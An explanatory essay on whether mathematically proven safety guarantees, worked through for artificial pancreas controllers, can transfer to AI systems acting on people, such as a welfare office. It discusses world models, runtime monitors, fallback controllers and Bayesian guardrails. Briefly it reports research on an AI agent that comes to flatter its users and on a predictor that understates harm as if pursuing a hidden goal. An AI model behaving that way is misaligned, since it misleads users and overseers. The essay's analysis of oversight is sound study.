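# Why physiological safety guarantees may not transfer to AI acting on people and institutions

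## What a safety guarantee for a medical controller promises

In control engineering, a safety guarantee is a mathematical argument that a machine will keep some quantity within acceptable limits as long as stated assumptions hold. Engineers have produced such arguments for aircraft, cars and medical devices. Some AI researchers want to do the same for AI systems, including those that act on people, such as the users of a chatbot or the claimants of a welfare office. A body and a welfare office are very different to control, so a method that works on one may well not work on the other. Whether it does depends on what a guarantee for a body promises. The artificial pancreas is a good example to study because several groups have written out its mathematics in full.

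### The parts of the problem

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lets tissue take up glucose from the blood, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm computes a dose, and a pump delivers it.

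Control engineers call the system that a controller acts on the *plant*, which here is the patient's glucose metabolism. The *controller* is the device or program that chooses the actions, here the dosing algorithm. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For glucose it is usually a range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Nobody can run a proof on a living body, so the proof also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the plant and its surroundings respond to the controller's actions. The *verifier* is the procedure, carried out by hand or by software, that proves that the controller meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The result is about the model, so it applies to the patient only as far as the model resembles the patient.

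### A theorem about three equations

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, take as their world model the Bergman minimal model, which dates from 1981 and tracks three quantities:

dG/dt = −S·G − X·(G + G₀) + D

dX/dt = −P₂·X + P₃·I

dI/dt = −n·(I + I₀) + u/V

G is the distance of blood glucose from the patient's resting level G₀, and I is the same for insulin in the blood. X is "remote" insulin action, the delayed effect of insulin on glucose. D is glucose coming in from a meal, u is the pump's infusion rate, and V is the volume through which the insulin spreads. Glucose drifts back towards its resting level at the rate S, falls faster when insulin is acting, and rises with food. Insulin action builds up while insulin is in the blood and fades at the rate P₂. Insulin clears at the rate n. This is a *mechanistic model*, built from known causal processes rather than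 fitted only to past behaviour.

Patients differ, and the same patient varies between morning and night. Singh and colleagues therefore leave S, P₂, P₃ and n unknown and assume only that each lies between two known limits. They treat meals the same way, letting D take any value from zero to some Dₘₐₓ at any time and without warning. A guarantee's *disturbance set* is the range of outside influences under which it is meant to hold. *Non-stationarity* is change over time in the relationships that a model describes, which the parameter intervals are meant to cover here.

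The pump affects glucose only indirectly, so the controller works through three layers. It uses the glucose level to compute a target for remote insulin action, uses that to compute a target for blood insulin, and uses that to set the pump rate. The target for insulin action is zero below 125 mg/dL, the middle of the band, and rises above that point to its ceiling, κ₁, at 180 mg/dL. Blood insulin also has a ceiling, κ₂, and the pump has a maximum rate. The design sets a tolerance around each of the two insulin targets that narrows with time.

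The theorem then has six conditions, all of them inequalities between rates. If they hold, and if the patient starts inside the band and the tolerances, glucose stays inside the band for all time and the pump never exceeds its limit. Two of the six concern glucose directly:

(κ₁ − pₓ − Δₓ)·(Gₘₐₓ + G₀) > Dₘₐₓ

−Sₘᵢₙ·Gₘᵢₙ > (pₓ + Δₓ)·(Gₘᵢₙ + G₀)

Here pₓ is the widest permitted gap between wanted and estimated insulin action, and Δₓ is the largest error in the estimate. Gₘₐₓ and Gₘᵢₙ are the edges of the band, measured from the resting level. The upper inequality requires that, at 180 mg/dL, the insulin action guaranteed to be present outweighs the effect of the largest possible meal. If a meal could raise glucose by 3.6 mg/dL a minute, that action would have to exceed 3.6/180, or 0.02 per minute. The lower inequality requires that, at 70 mg/dL, where the controller has already cut its demand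 to zero, the body's own recovery outweighs the insulin still at work. For a resting level of 80 and the population-average S of 0.028 per minute, the left side is 0.28, so leftover insulin action has to stay below 0.004 per minute. This margin is thin because a pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. The other four inequalities require that blood insulin and insulin action can rise and fall fast enough to follow their targets.

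The proof is by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time. Because it came from below, it must be rising or level at that moment. But at 180 the wanted insulin action is at its ceiling and the true action falls short of it by at most pₓ + Δₓ, so the upper inequality makes the rate of change negative. Glucose therefore cannot reach 180. The same reasoning works at 70 and for the two inner layers.

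The inequalities also imply that no real pump can protect against arbitrarily large meals. A larger Dₘₐₓ requires a larger κ₁, which requires a larger κ₂, which requires a stronger pump. A *vacuous guarantee* is one whose assumptions are so broad that no useful action can satisfy it, or whose bound is too weak to inform a decision.

The proof has weaknesses. The sensor gives only a noisy glucose reading, so a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for inferring hidden quantities from noisy measurements, has to estimate X and I. Singh and colleagues set the error bounds at three standard deviations of the filter's long-run uncertainty. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 0.3% of them would fall outside that bound at any given moment, so a guarantee that looks absolute depends on a statistical one. The filter also uses population-average parameters and has no term for meals, so its real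 errors after a large meal could well be larger than the ones it computes. The first layer of the control law uses the true glucose level, and none of the six inequalities includes the bound on errors in the glucose estimate.

### What the simulations add

Singh and colleagues tested the controller in a 72-hour simulation. The virtual patient ate ten unannounced meals of 25 to 70 grams of carbohydrate, including a late dinner on the third day. Glucose never left the band, although they report the peak as about 167, 155.62 and 170.48 mg/dL in different places, all below 180. With the same controller settings, glucose also stayed in the band for a second virtual patient who was three times as sensitive to insulin.

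The first run supports the theorem less strongly than the paper claims. The paper publishes no values for Dₘₐₓ or for the ceilings κ₁ and κ₂, so a reader cannot check that the six inequalities held in these runs. One of the rival controllers, which plans ahead using a linear model of the patient and has no such theorem, also kept both patients in the band the whole time. A further 300 runs varied the body's parameters by up to 30%, the timing of meals by up to an hour, and the size of meals, again without an excursion. That is encouraging, but a hundred runs without an excursion under one set of conditions are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

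In a harder test, Singh and colleagues applied their controller, without retuning it, to six virtual patients from an existing, more detailed simulator with 13 state variables. On average, glucose was in the band 99.65% of the time with no meals and 93.40% of the time with three meals a day. With meals, all six patients spent some time above 180.

These excursions break the specification, since the theorem allows none, but they look fine clinically. No simulated patient's glucose went below 70 or above 250, and the international target is only 70% of readings in range. This seems to be a case of *graceful degradation*, in which actual harm rises gradually rather than suddenly as reality departs from a guarantee's assumptions. But this mildness was observed in simulation and does not follow from the proof. Singh and colleagues list extending the theorem to the 13-state model as an open problem.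 They also leave the delays in the sensor and in insulin's absorption from under the skin for later work, and no human has yet worn the device.

So the proof covers three equations, with bounded parameters and bounded meals. Everything about richer models of the body is simulation.

### Two forms of guarantee

Write π for the controller, θ for the patient's parameters, and D for a whole pattern of meals over time. Let G(t) now be the actual glucose level, which depends on all three. The theorem above has this form:

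for every θ in Θ, every D in 𝒟 and every t ≥ 0: G(t) ∈ [70, 180]

The guarantee is that glucose stays in the band for every patient whose parameters lie in the stated set Θ and for any meals in the stated set 𝒟. This is a *worst-case guarantee*, a promise that the specification holds for every case in a stated set. It involves no probabilities, so a bizarre sequence of meals counts as much as an ordinary one if both are in 𝒟. The guarantee does not cover anything outside the stated sets.

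The alternative is a *statistical guarantee*, a promise that violations stay below a stated rate under a stated probability distribution:

Pr[ G(t) ∈ [70, 180] for all t from 0 to T ] ≥ 1 − δ, where (θ, D) is a random draw from P

If a patient is drawn at random from the population that P describes and eats as P describes, the chance that their glucose stays in the band throughout the period T is at least 1 − δ. This guarantee permits disasters if they are rare enough, but it requires someone to supply a correct P.

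If a worst-case guarantee holds on a set, and a random draw from P lands in that set with probability 1 − δ, then the statistical guarantee holds with the same δ. A statistical guarantee derived this way is only as reliable as the estimate of how much of the population the set contains.

*Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues, 2017) gives a worked example of the statistical form. It used a richer model of glucose than Bergman's, with eight state variables, and a simple, widely used type of controller that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Software searched for the controller settings that minimise the probability of glucose leaving a wide band of 4 to 16 millimoles per litre (about 72 to 288 mg/dL). Only the day's three meals varied randomly, with sizes scattered around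 40, 90 and 60 grams and gaps of around five hours. There was one virtual patient, so θ was fixed and only D was drawn at random. A guarantee for a patient taken at random from a population would also need a distribution over bodies.

With their safest controller, the probability that glucose leaves the band during a day is between 0.196 and 0.246, at 99% confidence. The 99% describes how far to trust the interval, which was estimated by random sampling, using software that solves each sampled case to a guaranteed numerical precision. In the formula, δ is about a quarter. The guarantee is rigorous but not very comforting, although in simulations of 1,000 sets of meals the excursions were brief and glucose never went too low. With the pump left on a constant background dose, the probability of leaving the band was at least 0.97.

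The same work contains a worst-case result. For the safest controller, the software showed that glucose stays in the wide band for 12 hours after any first meal of up to about 88 grams. Shmarov and colleagues attribute the failures to the size of the second meal of the simulated day, which averaged 90 grams. So one device can have both forms of guarantee, and the worst-case result helps to explain the statistical one.

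Two years later, much the same group set the required probability in advance. In *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019) looked for a controller that would satisfy its specification over 24 hours with probability at least 0.95. This time they included sensor noise and required glucose to settle near its target by the end of the day. The 99% interval for the best controller's probability of success ran from 0.942 to 0.992. The procedure did not certify this controller because the lower end of the interval was just below 0.95, although most of the interval was above it.

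### Where the patient's behaviour comes in

The term D represents meals, and people decide what to eat. They may skip lunch or have cake at a birthday party. Every one of these proofs therefore depends on a claim about what people will eat, as well as on physiology.

Exercise matters too, because it speeds up glucose uptake and so reduces the insulin a patient needs. *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (Paoletti, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents a controller that accounts for both meals and exercise. It describes a patient's behaviour at any moment with three numbers: the rate of eating carbohydrate, the share of muscle mass in use, and oxygen consumption as a percentage of the person's maximum, which is about 8% at rest and 90% in intense exercise. The first commercial artificial pancreas required its wearer to announce each meal by hand.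 To remove that requirement, Paoletti and colleagues used past records to learn the sets in which the three numbers are likely to lie at different times. They built the sets to cover the unknown true distribution with a prescribed probability, which provides the bridge described above using data instead of an assumption.

At each step, the controller chooses the insulin doses that give the best result over the next 150 minutes under the worst behaviour in the learned set. A companion algorithm uses sensor readings to estimate whether the patient has just eaten or exercised, and these estimates can update the sets. In simulations, including some with virtual patients modelled on a US national health survey, glucose stayed at safe levels between 84% and 100% of the time. Choosing the best doses for the worst case does not prove that glucose will stay safe in that case, as the 84% result shows.

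The guarantee already includes human behaviour as a set of possible inputs. The method uses past records to define that set, so it relies on next month's meals resembling last month's. That may be a reasonable assumption for one person with settled habits.

### Why it works as well as it does

Several features of glucose control make these results possible, and most of them are easy to overlook because they come free with a body.

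The models treat glucose and insulin as masses that pass between compartments such as the gut, the blood and the tissues. Whatever leaves one compartment must enter another or be used up, which rules out most of the wild behaviour a model would otherwise have to allow. Rates are also limited. Food takes time to absorb, insulin clears at a speed within a known range, and the pump has a maximum rate. The six inequalities of Singh and colleagues compare such limits and could not be written without them.

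The state consists of a few variables that can be measured or estimated. A sensor reads glucose every five minutes, and an algorithm can use those readings to make frequent but imperfect estimates of the hidden variables. If something goes wrong, the readings show it within the hour.

The computed guarantees in the two papers by Shmarov's group cover only 12 or 24 hours. The theorem of Singh and colleagues formally covers all future time, but only if the bounds on the body and on meals always hold. In practice, a doctor can revise those bounds at the next appointment.

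Insulin has the same effect on tissue whether or not anyone has published the dosing algorithm. However, a patient can learn how the device behaves and enter a meal that never took place, and an attacker could in principle falsify the sensor's readings. The models above include neither possibility. In these models, meals and exercise vary, but not in response to the controller.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and the question of transfer

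*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI. It defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or some comparable assurance. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A model that errs this way allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, and is called a *sound over-approximation*. In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. This allows both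 forms of guarantee, since the verifier can check every distribution in the set and use the probabilities within each. The paper also recommends a *runtime monitor*, which compares observations with the world model during use and triggers a fallback when they disagree.

An artificial pancreas with a proof fits this definition quite well. But Dalrymple and colleagues have much wider uses in mind, and concede that people may not be able to write an accurate enough world model by hand for AI systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy. A machine would then have to learn the model, or modellers could represent human behaviour using *nondeterminism*, as a set of possible behaviours that have no probabilities attached and must all be checked.

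Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of housing benefit for two million households. The system can pay a claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence. The specification might be that no eligible household waits more than 30 days for its money. The plant is now the claimants, their landlords and employers, the case officers and the appeal tribunals.

Some of what made glucose tractable also applies here. Accounts still have to balance, and the office can count its payments. But the number of people who decide to apply is not conserved, and no clearance rate limits how fast a rumour about a new rule can spread. The office learns about incomes from forms that may be months out of date, and its horizon is years. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how a guarantee weakens over many steps. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof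 over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 75% for a day of glucose control in five-minute steps and 16% for five years of daily decisions.

The claimants, unlike the liver, can learn the controller's rules. Some will turn down extra shifts once they know where the income threshold lies. This is a *reflexive response*, a change in people's behaviour caused by the controller's presence, predictions or rules. Others may submit invented claims to see which ones are approved. They are *strategic adversaries*, people who observe the controller and choose their behaviour to defeat or exploit it. A system that only gives advice can cause similar problems. If it tells a million people that Tuesday is the quiet day to apply, so many will apply on Tuesday that it will no longer be quiet.

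In the notation used for glucose, Θ would have to describe the households and the institutions around them, and 𝒟 would have to cover everything that might happen to them or that they might decide to do. Transfer depends on whether anyone can define a Θ and a 𝒟 wide enough to include what people will really do, yet narrow enough that some useful policy still passes the verifier.

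## The case that guarantees can cover human behaviour

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that a guarantee requires something weaker than detailed prediction of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. But a dosing algorithm does not have to predict what a patient will eat for lunch if it can handle any lunch up to a certain size. A benefits system might likewise be able to handle anything its claimants could plausibly do.

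### Sets of behaviours instead of predictions

The proposal is to model people nondeterministically, so that the verifier checks a whole set of possible behaviours for each person. Each behaviour can involve chance. For example, the model could specify that a claimant's probability of answering a letter within ten days lies between 60% and 90%, but not where in that range it lies.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. If this is true, any safety proof that relies only on that fact also holds for the real machine.

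Let R(s, a) be the set of everything that could really happen after the system takes action a in situation s, and let M(s, a) be the set of everything the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if

R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) for every s and a

If every outcome in M is acceptable, every outcome in R must be acceptable too, and nobody needs to know exactly what R contains. This is the best part of the proponents' case, because bounding what people might do is much easier than predicting what they will do.

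The verifier also rejects some harmless actions. Ammann gives the example of a virus, where predicting how ill it will make someone would require an impossible amount of measurement and computation. To guarantee that it cannot infect people at all, she suggests checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair could let it in. She accepts that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. For software, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and let all other programs through, so a filter that blocks all the dangerous ones must also block some harmless ones.

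Nobody has a list of human behaviours comparable to biologists' lists of proteins, and one commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another commenter suggested assuming that people are psychologically safe from any hostile message of fewer than N bits, letting the AI communicate one bit per use, and limiting the number of uses to N. The one-bit limit comes from Ammann's proposal to require a proof that a solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. The commenter conceded that nobody knows a good value for N. Such a limit might suit an AI that designs a pump, but a system that advises claimants has to communicate far more.

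### Strong models of machines, weak models of people

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

- Level 0: no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
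- Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model at all, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Engineers can model one system's sensors at level 5 and its dealings with people at a much lower level. This is sensible, but how much it helps depends on the specification. Claimants' behaviour hardly affects a proof that the payment software never pays the same claim twice, but a proof that no eligible household waits more than 30 days depends on how many people apply and how quickly they return their forms. The second proof is therefore only as reliable as the weak, social part of the model.

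*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a system cannot be certified unless its world model covers the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that engineers should build such models with symbolic AI or established software methods rather than neural networks, so that they can prove properties of the models. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up the writing of formal models while human experts audit the result, which could greatly reduce the work of building them. But a sound over-approximation must include every possible behaviour, and an auditor reading a list of behaviours can judge whether each one makes sense more easily than whether any are missing.

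### How a wide set can rule out every useful action

Suppose an AI system at the housing benefit office texts households, inviting them to come in tomorrow and renew their claims. The office can see 600 visitors a day, and 200 come without an invitation. The specification is that no more than 600 people turn up, and the system chooses the number of texts, x. The number it may send depends on which human behaviour the model includes.

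| What the model allows | Most visitors after x texts | Largest x that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% of invited households come | 200 + 0.4x | 1,000 |
| Any number of invited households come | 200 + x | 400 |
| Each invited household may also bring nine others | 200 + 10x | 40 |
| Any of the two million households may hear about a text and come | 2,000,000 if x is at least 1 | 0 |

Each row includes every case in the row above it and adds more. Widening the set can never add a permitted action, because the verifier rejects an action if even one case is bad. None of the additions is absurd; a text about money, for example, could well spread on social media. But with the last addition, the only permitted choice is to send nothing, so the guarantee is vacuous even though the proof is valid.

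Sending nothing can also do harm, because households that fail to renew lose their benefit. If the specification also requires the office to invite every household before its claim expires, no action passes on a day when any claim is due to expire. If the model allows a rumour to start without a text, even sending nothing fails the original specification.

A defender would reply that a sensible modeller leaves out the two-million-household stampede, which seems right. The model is then no longer a sound over-approximation of everything that could happen, and the guarantee depends on a judgement that the excluded behaviour is rare. A commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop where the original proposal was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous. That is too strong as a general claim, since the artificial pancreas's meal limits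 exclude some conceivable meals and are still useful. Its designers can defend those limits by citing how much people can eat, but a modeller of the benefits office has no equally firm limit on how far a rumour can spread.

### Where the error rate would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues would account for behaviour outside the model with a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability of staying safe over n steps, where ε is the highest probability that the model goes wrong at the next step, given that it has been right so far. For n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.90 if ε is 0.0001 and about 0.37 if ε is 0.001. The true probability of staying safe may be higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

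Without the condition "given that the model has been right so far", ε limits only how often the model is wrong at each step on average over all possible histories. The strongest guarantee that then holds in general is 1 − nε, which is still 0.90 for the smaller ε but zero for the larger one.

To get 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.00001. Showing this from experience, at 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent steps without a single error. Glucose control in five-minute steps would need about a day's data from each of a thousand patients. Readings five minutes apart are not independent, but there are plenty of patients. An office that revises its policy once a day would need about 820 years. Pooling the records of many offices would help only if their models went wrong independently, but a change in the law or a rumour can affect all of them at once.

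The usual tests of world models would not supply ε either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a model's safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning, execution or feedback. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that existing metrics often assume a reference model for comparison, which doesn't help when the correct model is indeterminate. There is no such reference model for how tenants deal with a welfare office.

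The error rate ε also depends on what the controller does. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that people near a robot change their movements in response to its path, and that ethical limits on using data about people make it hard to build large datasets of such interactions. People may also change their behaviour in response to new benefit rules, so an error rate measured under last year's rules may be wrong for this year's.

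The best precedent is probably the work of Paoletti and colleagues, who used past records of meals and exercise to learn sets that cover a patient's behaviour with a chosen probability. An office could do the same with application rates, and its ε would be defensible as long as next year resembled the years in its records.

### Monitors, short horizons and fallbacks

If nobody can establish a small ε in advance, engineers can still use a runtime monitor to try to detect when the model is wrong. In the office example, if the model allows at most 40% of invited households to come and 55% do, the monitor has found an error and the system should hand control to something more cautious. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, so the engineers approximated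 it with three extra springs. The approximation has no certified error bound, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, and she suggests that a monitor could switch to a backup controller if the ball behaved differently from the model.

The commenter who objected to over-approximations thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This objection applies only to unconditional guarantees. A proof about a model doesn't establish that the model fits the real system, which is what monitoring checks.

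Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting the system operate for a short, fixed period and requiring a new verification before it can continue. With ε at 0.001, a ten-step guarantee holds with probability 0.99. But a hundred such periods in a row make 1,000 steps, and the bound for the whole run is again 0.37. Shorter periods improve the overall bound only if something useful happens between them, such as correcting the model or switching to a fallback.

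Ammann describes a design for making that switch, the black-box simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple, conservative one. The verifier looks at least two steps ahead and checks that the simple controller could still bring the plant back to safety from wherever it would then be. If the check fails, the simple controller takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. Many short proofs replace one long one, which makes the design attractive for machines.

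The design needs a safe fallback and a region from which the fallback can recover. An insulin pump's known fallback is to return to a preset background dose and sound an alarm so that the patient takes over. This fallback depends on someone taking over. In simulations by Shmarov and colleagues, a virtual patient on a constant dose and three meals a day was almost certain to leave even the wide glucose band within a day.

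Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that some systems cannot simply be switched off. Their example is a self-driving car in motion, which needs a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state. A car can usually pull over and stop, but if a payment system stops, tenants miss their rent payments. If a central bank suspends the system that sets its interest rate, the old rate stays in force, which is itself a policy that affects borrowers and prices.

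A benefits office has a better fallback than stopping payments. It can keep paying everyone last month's amount. This would probably do limited harm for a few weeks. After that, new claimants would have nothing, and people whose income had risen would be building up overpayments that the office might later reclaim. How long the fallback stays tolerable depends on how many people apply, move or stop reporting changes. The office therefore needs a model of people to determine when it can still recover, and it would be relying on that model just after the monitor had found a model of the same people to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues would give the fallback its own world model with weaker assumptions, which helps if the fallback still passes verification under them.

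### The Bayesian version

Another approach is to consider many theories about the world and guard against the risks under every plausible one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, it can never underestimate the true risk. It should still ignore members whose theories the evidence has practically ruled out.

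Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates by Bayes' rule as data come in. The system then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Write τ* for the true theory and K for the theories it keeps. The main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

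probability of harm under τ* ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory in K

provided that α < δ × (prior probability of τ*)

The proof relies on the data coming from the true theory, so they seldom count heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above α. No group of theories can have a combined probability above 1, so the true theory always passes the test for K, and the highest estimate in K is at least as high as the true one. A guardrail can then reject any action whose highest estimate exceeds a limit C.

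This result suits human behaviour better than most statistical results because it does not require observations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. A theory can include trends, fashions and reactions to the system itself. But the true theory must be among those the system considers, with a prior probability above zero. For the benefits office, the true theory would be a correct probability distribution over everything the office will ever observe.

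Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simple game in which this assumption holds. In each round, an agent chooses among ten actions with uncertain payoffs. If a payoff exceeds a threshold, an explosion kills the agent and ends the game, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible rules for the payoffs, all equally likely at the start. For a δ of 0.05, α has to be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for almost every rule that the data have not practically eliminated. When they set α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the risk over all the rules.

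So the cautious setting was close to vacuous even in a game with a complete list of theories. A guardrail that knew the true rule and allowed any action with a risk of up to 0.1 still had a high death rate, because a risk of 0.1 in each of 25 rounds compounds to a 93% chance of dying. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list limiting overcaution and removing the need for one theory that gets everything right as open problems.

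If the true theory is missing, a system with independent data settles on the theories whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. Such a theory can predict ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about a bank run. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a related failure, in which an AI agent with a misspecified model of its situation can settle on flattering its users even when honesty brings more reward.

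Later work develops the approach but does not remove this difficulty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and vetoes another system's actions if their estimated probability of harm is too high. The paper acknowledges that these estimates become undefined when a scenario has a probability of practically zero, and suggests that the AI reject such cases. Rejecting them is prudent, but institutions most need guidance in unprecedented situations.

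*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions about training, the process is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates harm as if it were pursuing a hidden goal. The paper defines safety relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data. It leaves open whether those data reveal the relevant hazards, so the theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. For a welfare office, such mistakes about its claimants may well be a bigger danger than systematic understatement. The paper's guardrail also compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, so it can allow an action when both options are bad.

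### Whether dangerous AI implies good world models

The proponents' most ambitious argument starts from the most worrying scenarios, in which an AI reliably carries out complicated plans in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This second point is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it does not show that anyone can make an adequate one.

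The inference from danger has some mathematical support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can achieve any goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. If an action leads to a particular next state with probability P, an algorithm that queries the agent can recover P with an error of at most

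√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that handles longer chains of sub-goals must therefore have a more accurate model, but the bound is much less informative about rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an event with a probability of one half. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires. An overlooked event with that probability at each step is enough to reduce the probability that a guarantee holds for a thousand steps to 0.37.

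This is because a plan needs only one path that works. A fraudster who wants money from the benefits office needs one type of claim that one tired clerk will approve, and can choose the clerk, the day and the story. If something unexpected happens, the fraudster can try again elsewhere. The office's guarantee, however, has to cover every clerk and every story. An AI could therefore know enough about people to be dangerous even if that knowledge is too limited for anyone to prove it safe.

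A reliable plan also has to deal with many things that could go wrong, and the designers of a safe system, like planners, can choose which actions to use. They can allow only actions whose consequences are easy to bound. But they must then bound everything people might do in response, including rare responses that a competent planner can ignore.

The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely and whose rules never change, and a society is not such an environment. Richens and colleagues' algorithm recovers the model by querying an agent that is already competent. If this were the only way to get a good model of people, someone would have to build the dangerous system before using its model to verify a safe one.

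## The case that no such guarantee is available

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues, among other things, that if only a dangerous AI could supply a good model of people, the model would arrive too late to keep that AI safe. His essay criticises Dalrymple and colleagues and also a bolder paper by Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), *Provably safe systems*, which argues that proof is the only way to guarantee safe artificial general intelligence. A short talk by Hatfield-Dodds (2024), *Formal Verification is Overrated*, discusses some of the same issues from the viewpoint of a maintainer of a widely used software-testing library.

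Some of the sceptics' arguments count equally against a safety guarantee for an artificial pancreas, so they can't explain why a guarantee might hold for the device but fail for a benefits office. Only arguments that depend on something specific to people or institutions can explain that difference.

### Objections that also apply to a pump

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to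 about 40%.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the world model only shifts the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Both are right about the gap, but the theorem of Singh and colleagues has the same gap, because it applies to a three-equation model rather than an actual patient. The objection rules out a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the world, and Ammann replies that nobody is offering one. She also rejects the idea that the only options are certainty and a mere estimate. A proof can establish that the chance of some failure is at most 1%, or that a computed risk estimate will approach a valid bound given enough computing time. Both are useful intermediate options, although they still depend on the model.

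Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the starting conditions a precise model would need. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes. This problem is less serious for a guarantee, which needs a sound bound rather than an exact forecast. The artificial pancreas already works with estimates of quantities it cannot measure.

Critics of the programme sometimes assume that it has to prove more than it does. Dickson assumes that showing a DNA sequence to be harmless would mean simulating whole human bodies for years, when one of the most advanced simulations he could find covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered, in a comment under Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had never proposed to judge sequences automatically.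 A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine cannot make anything else. A commenter on Dickson's essay complained more generally that Dickson criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's strongest claims and then treats the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as the same. This defence seems fair for DNA, but it doesn't help much with a benefits office if the guarantee has to cover whether people get their money.

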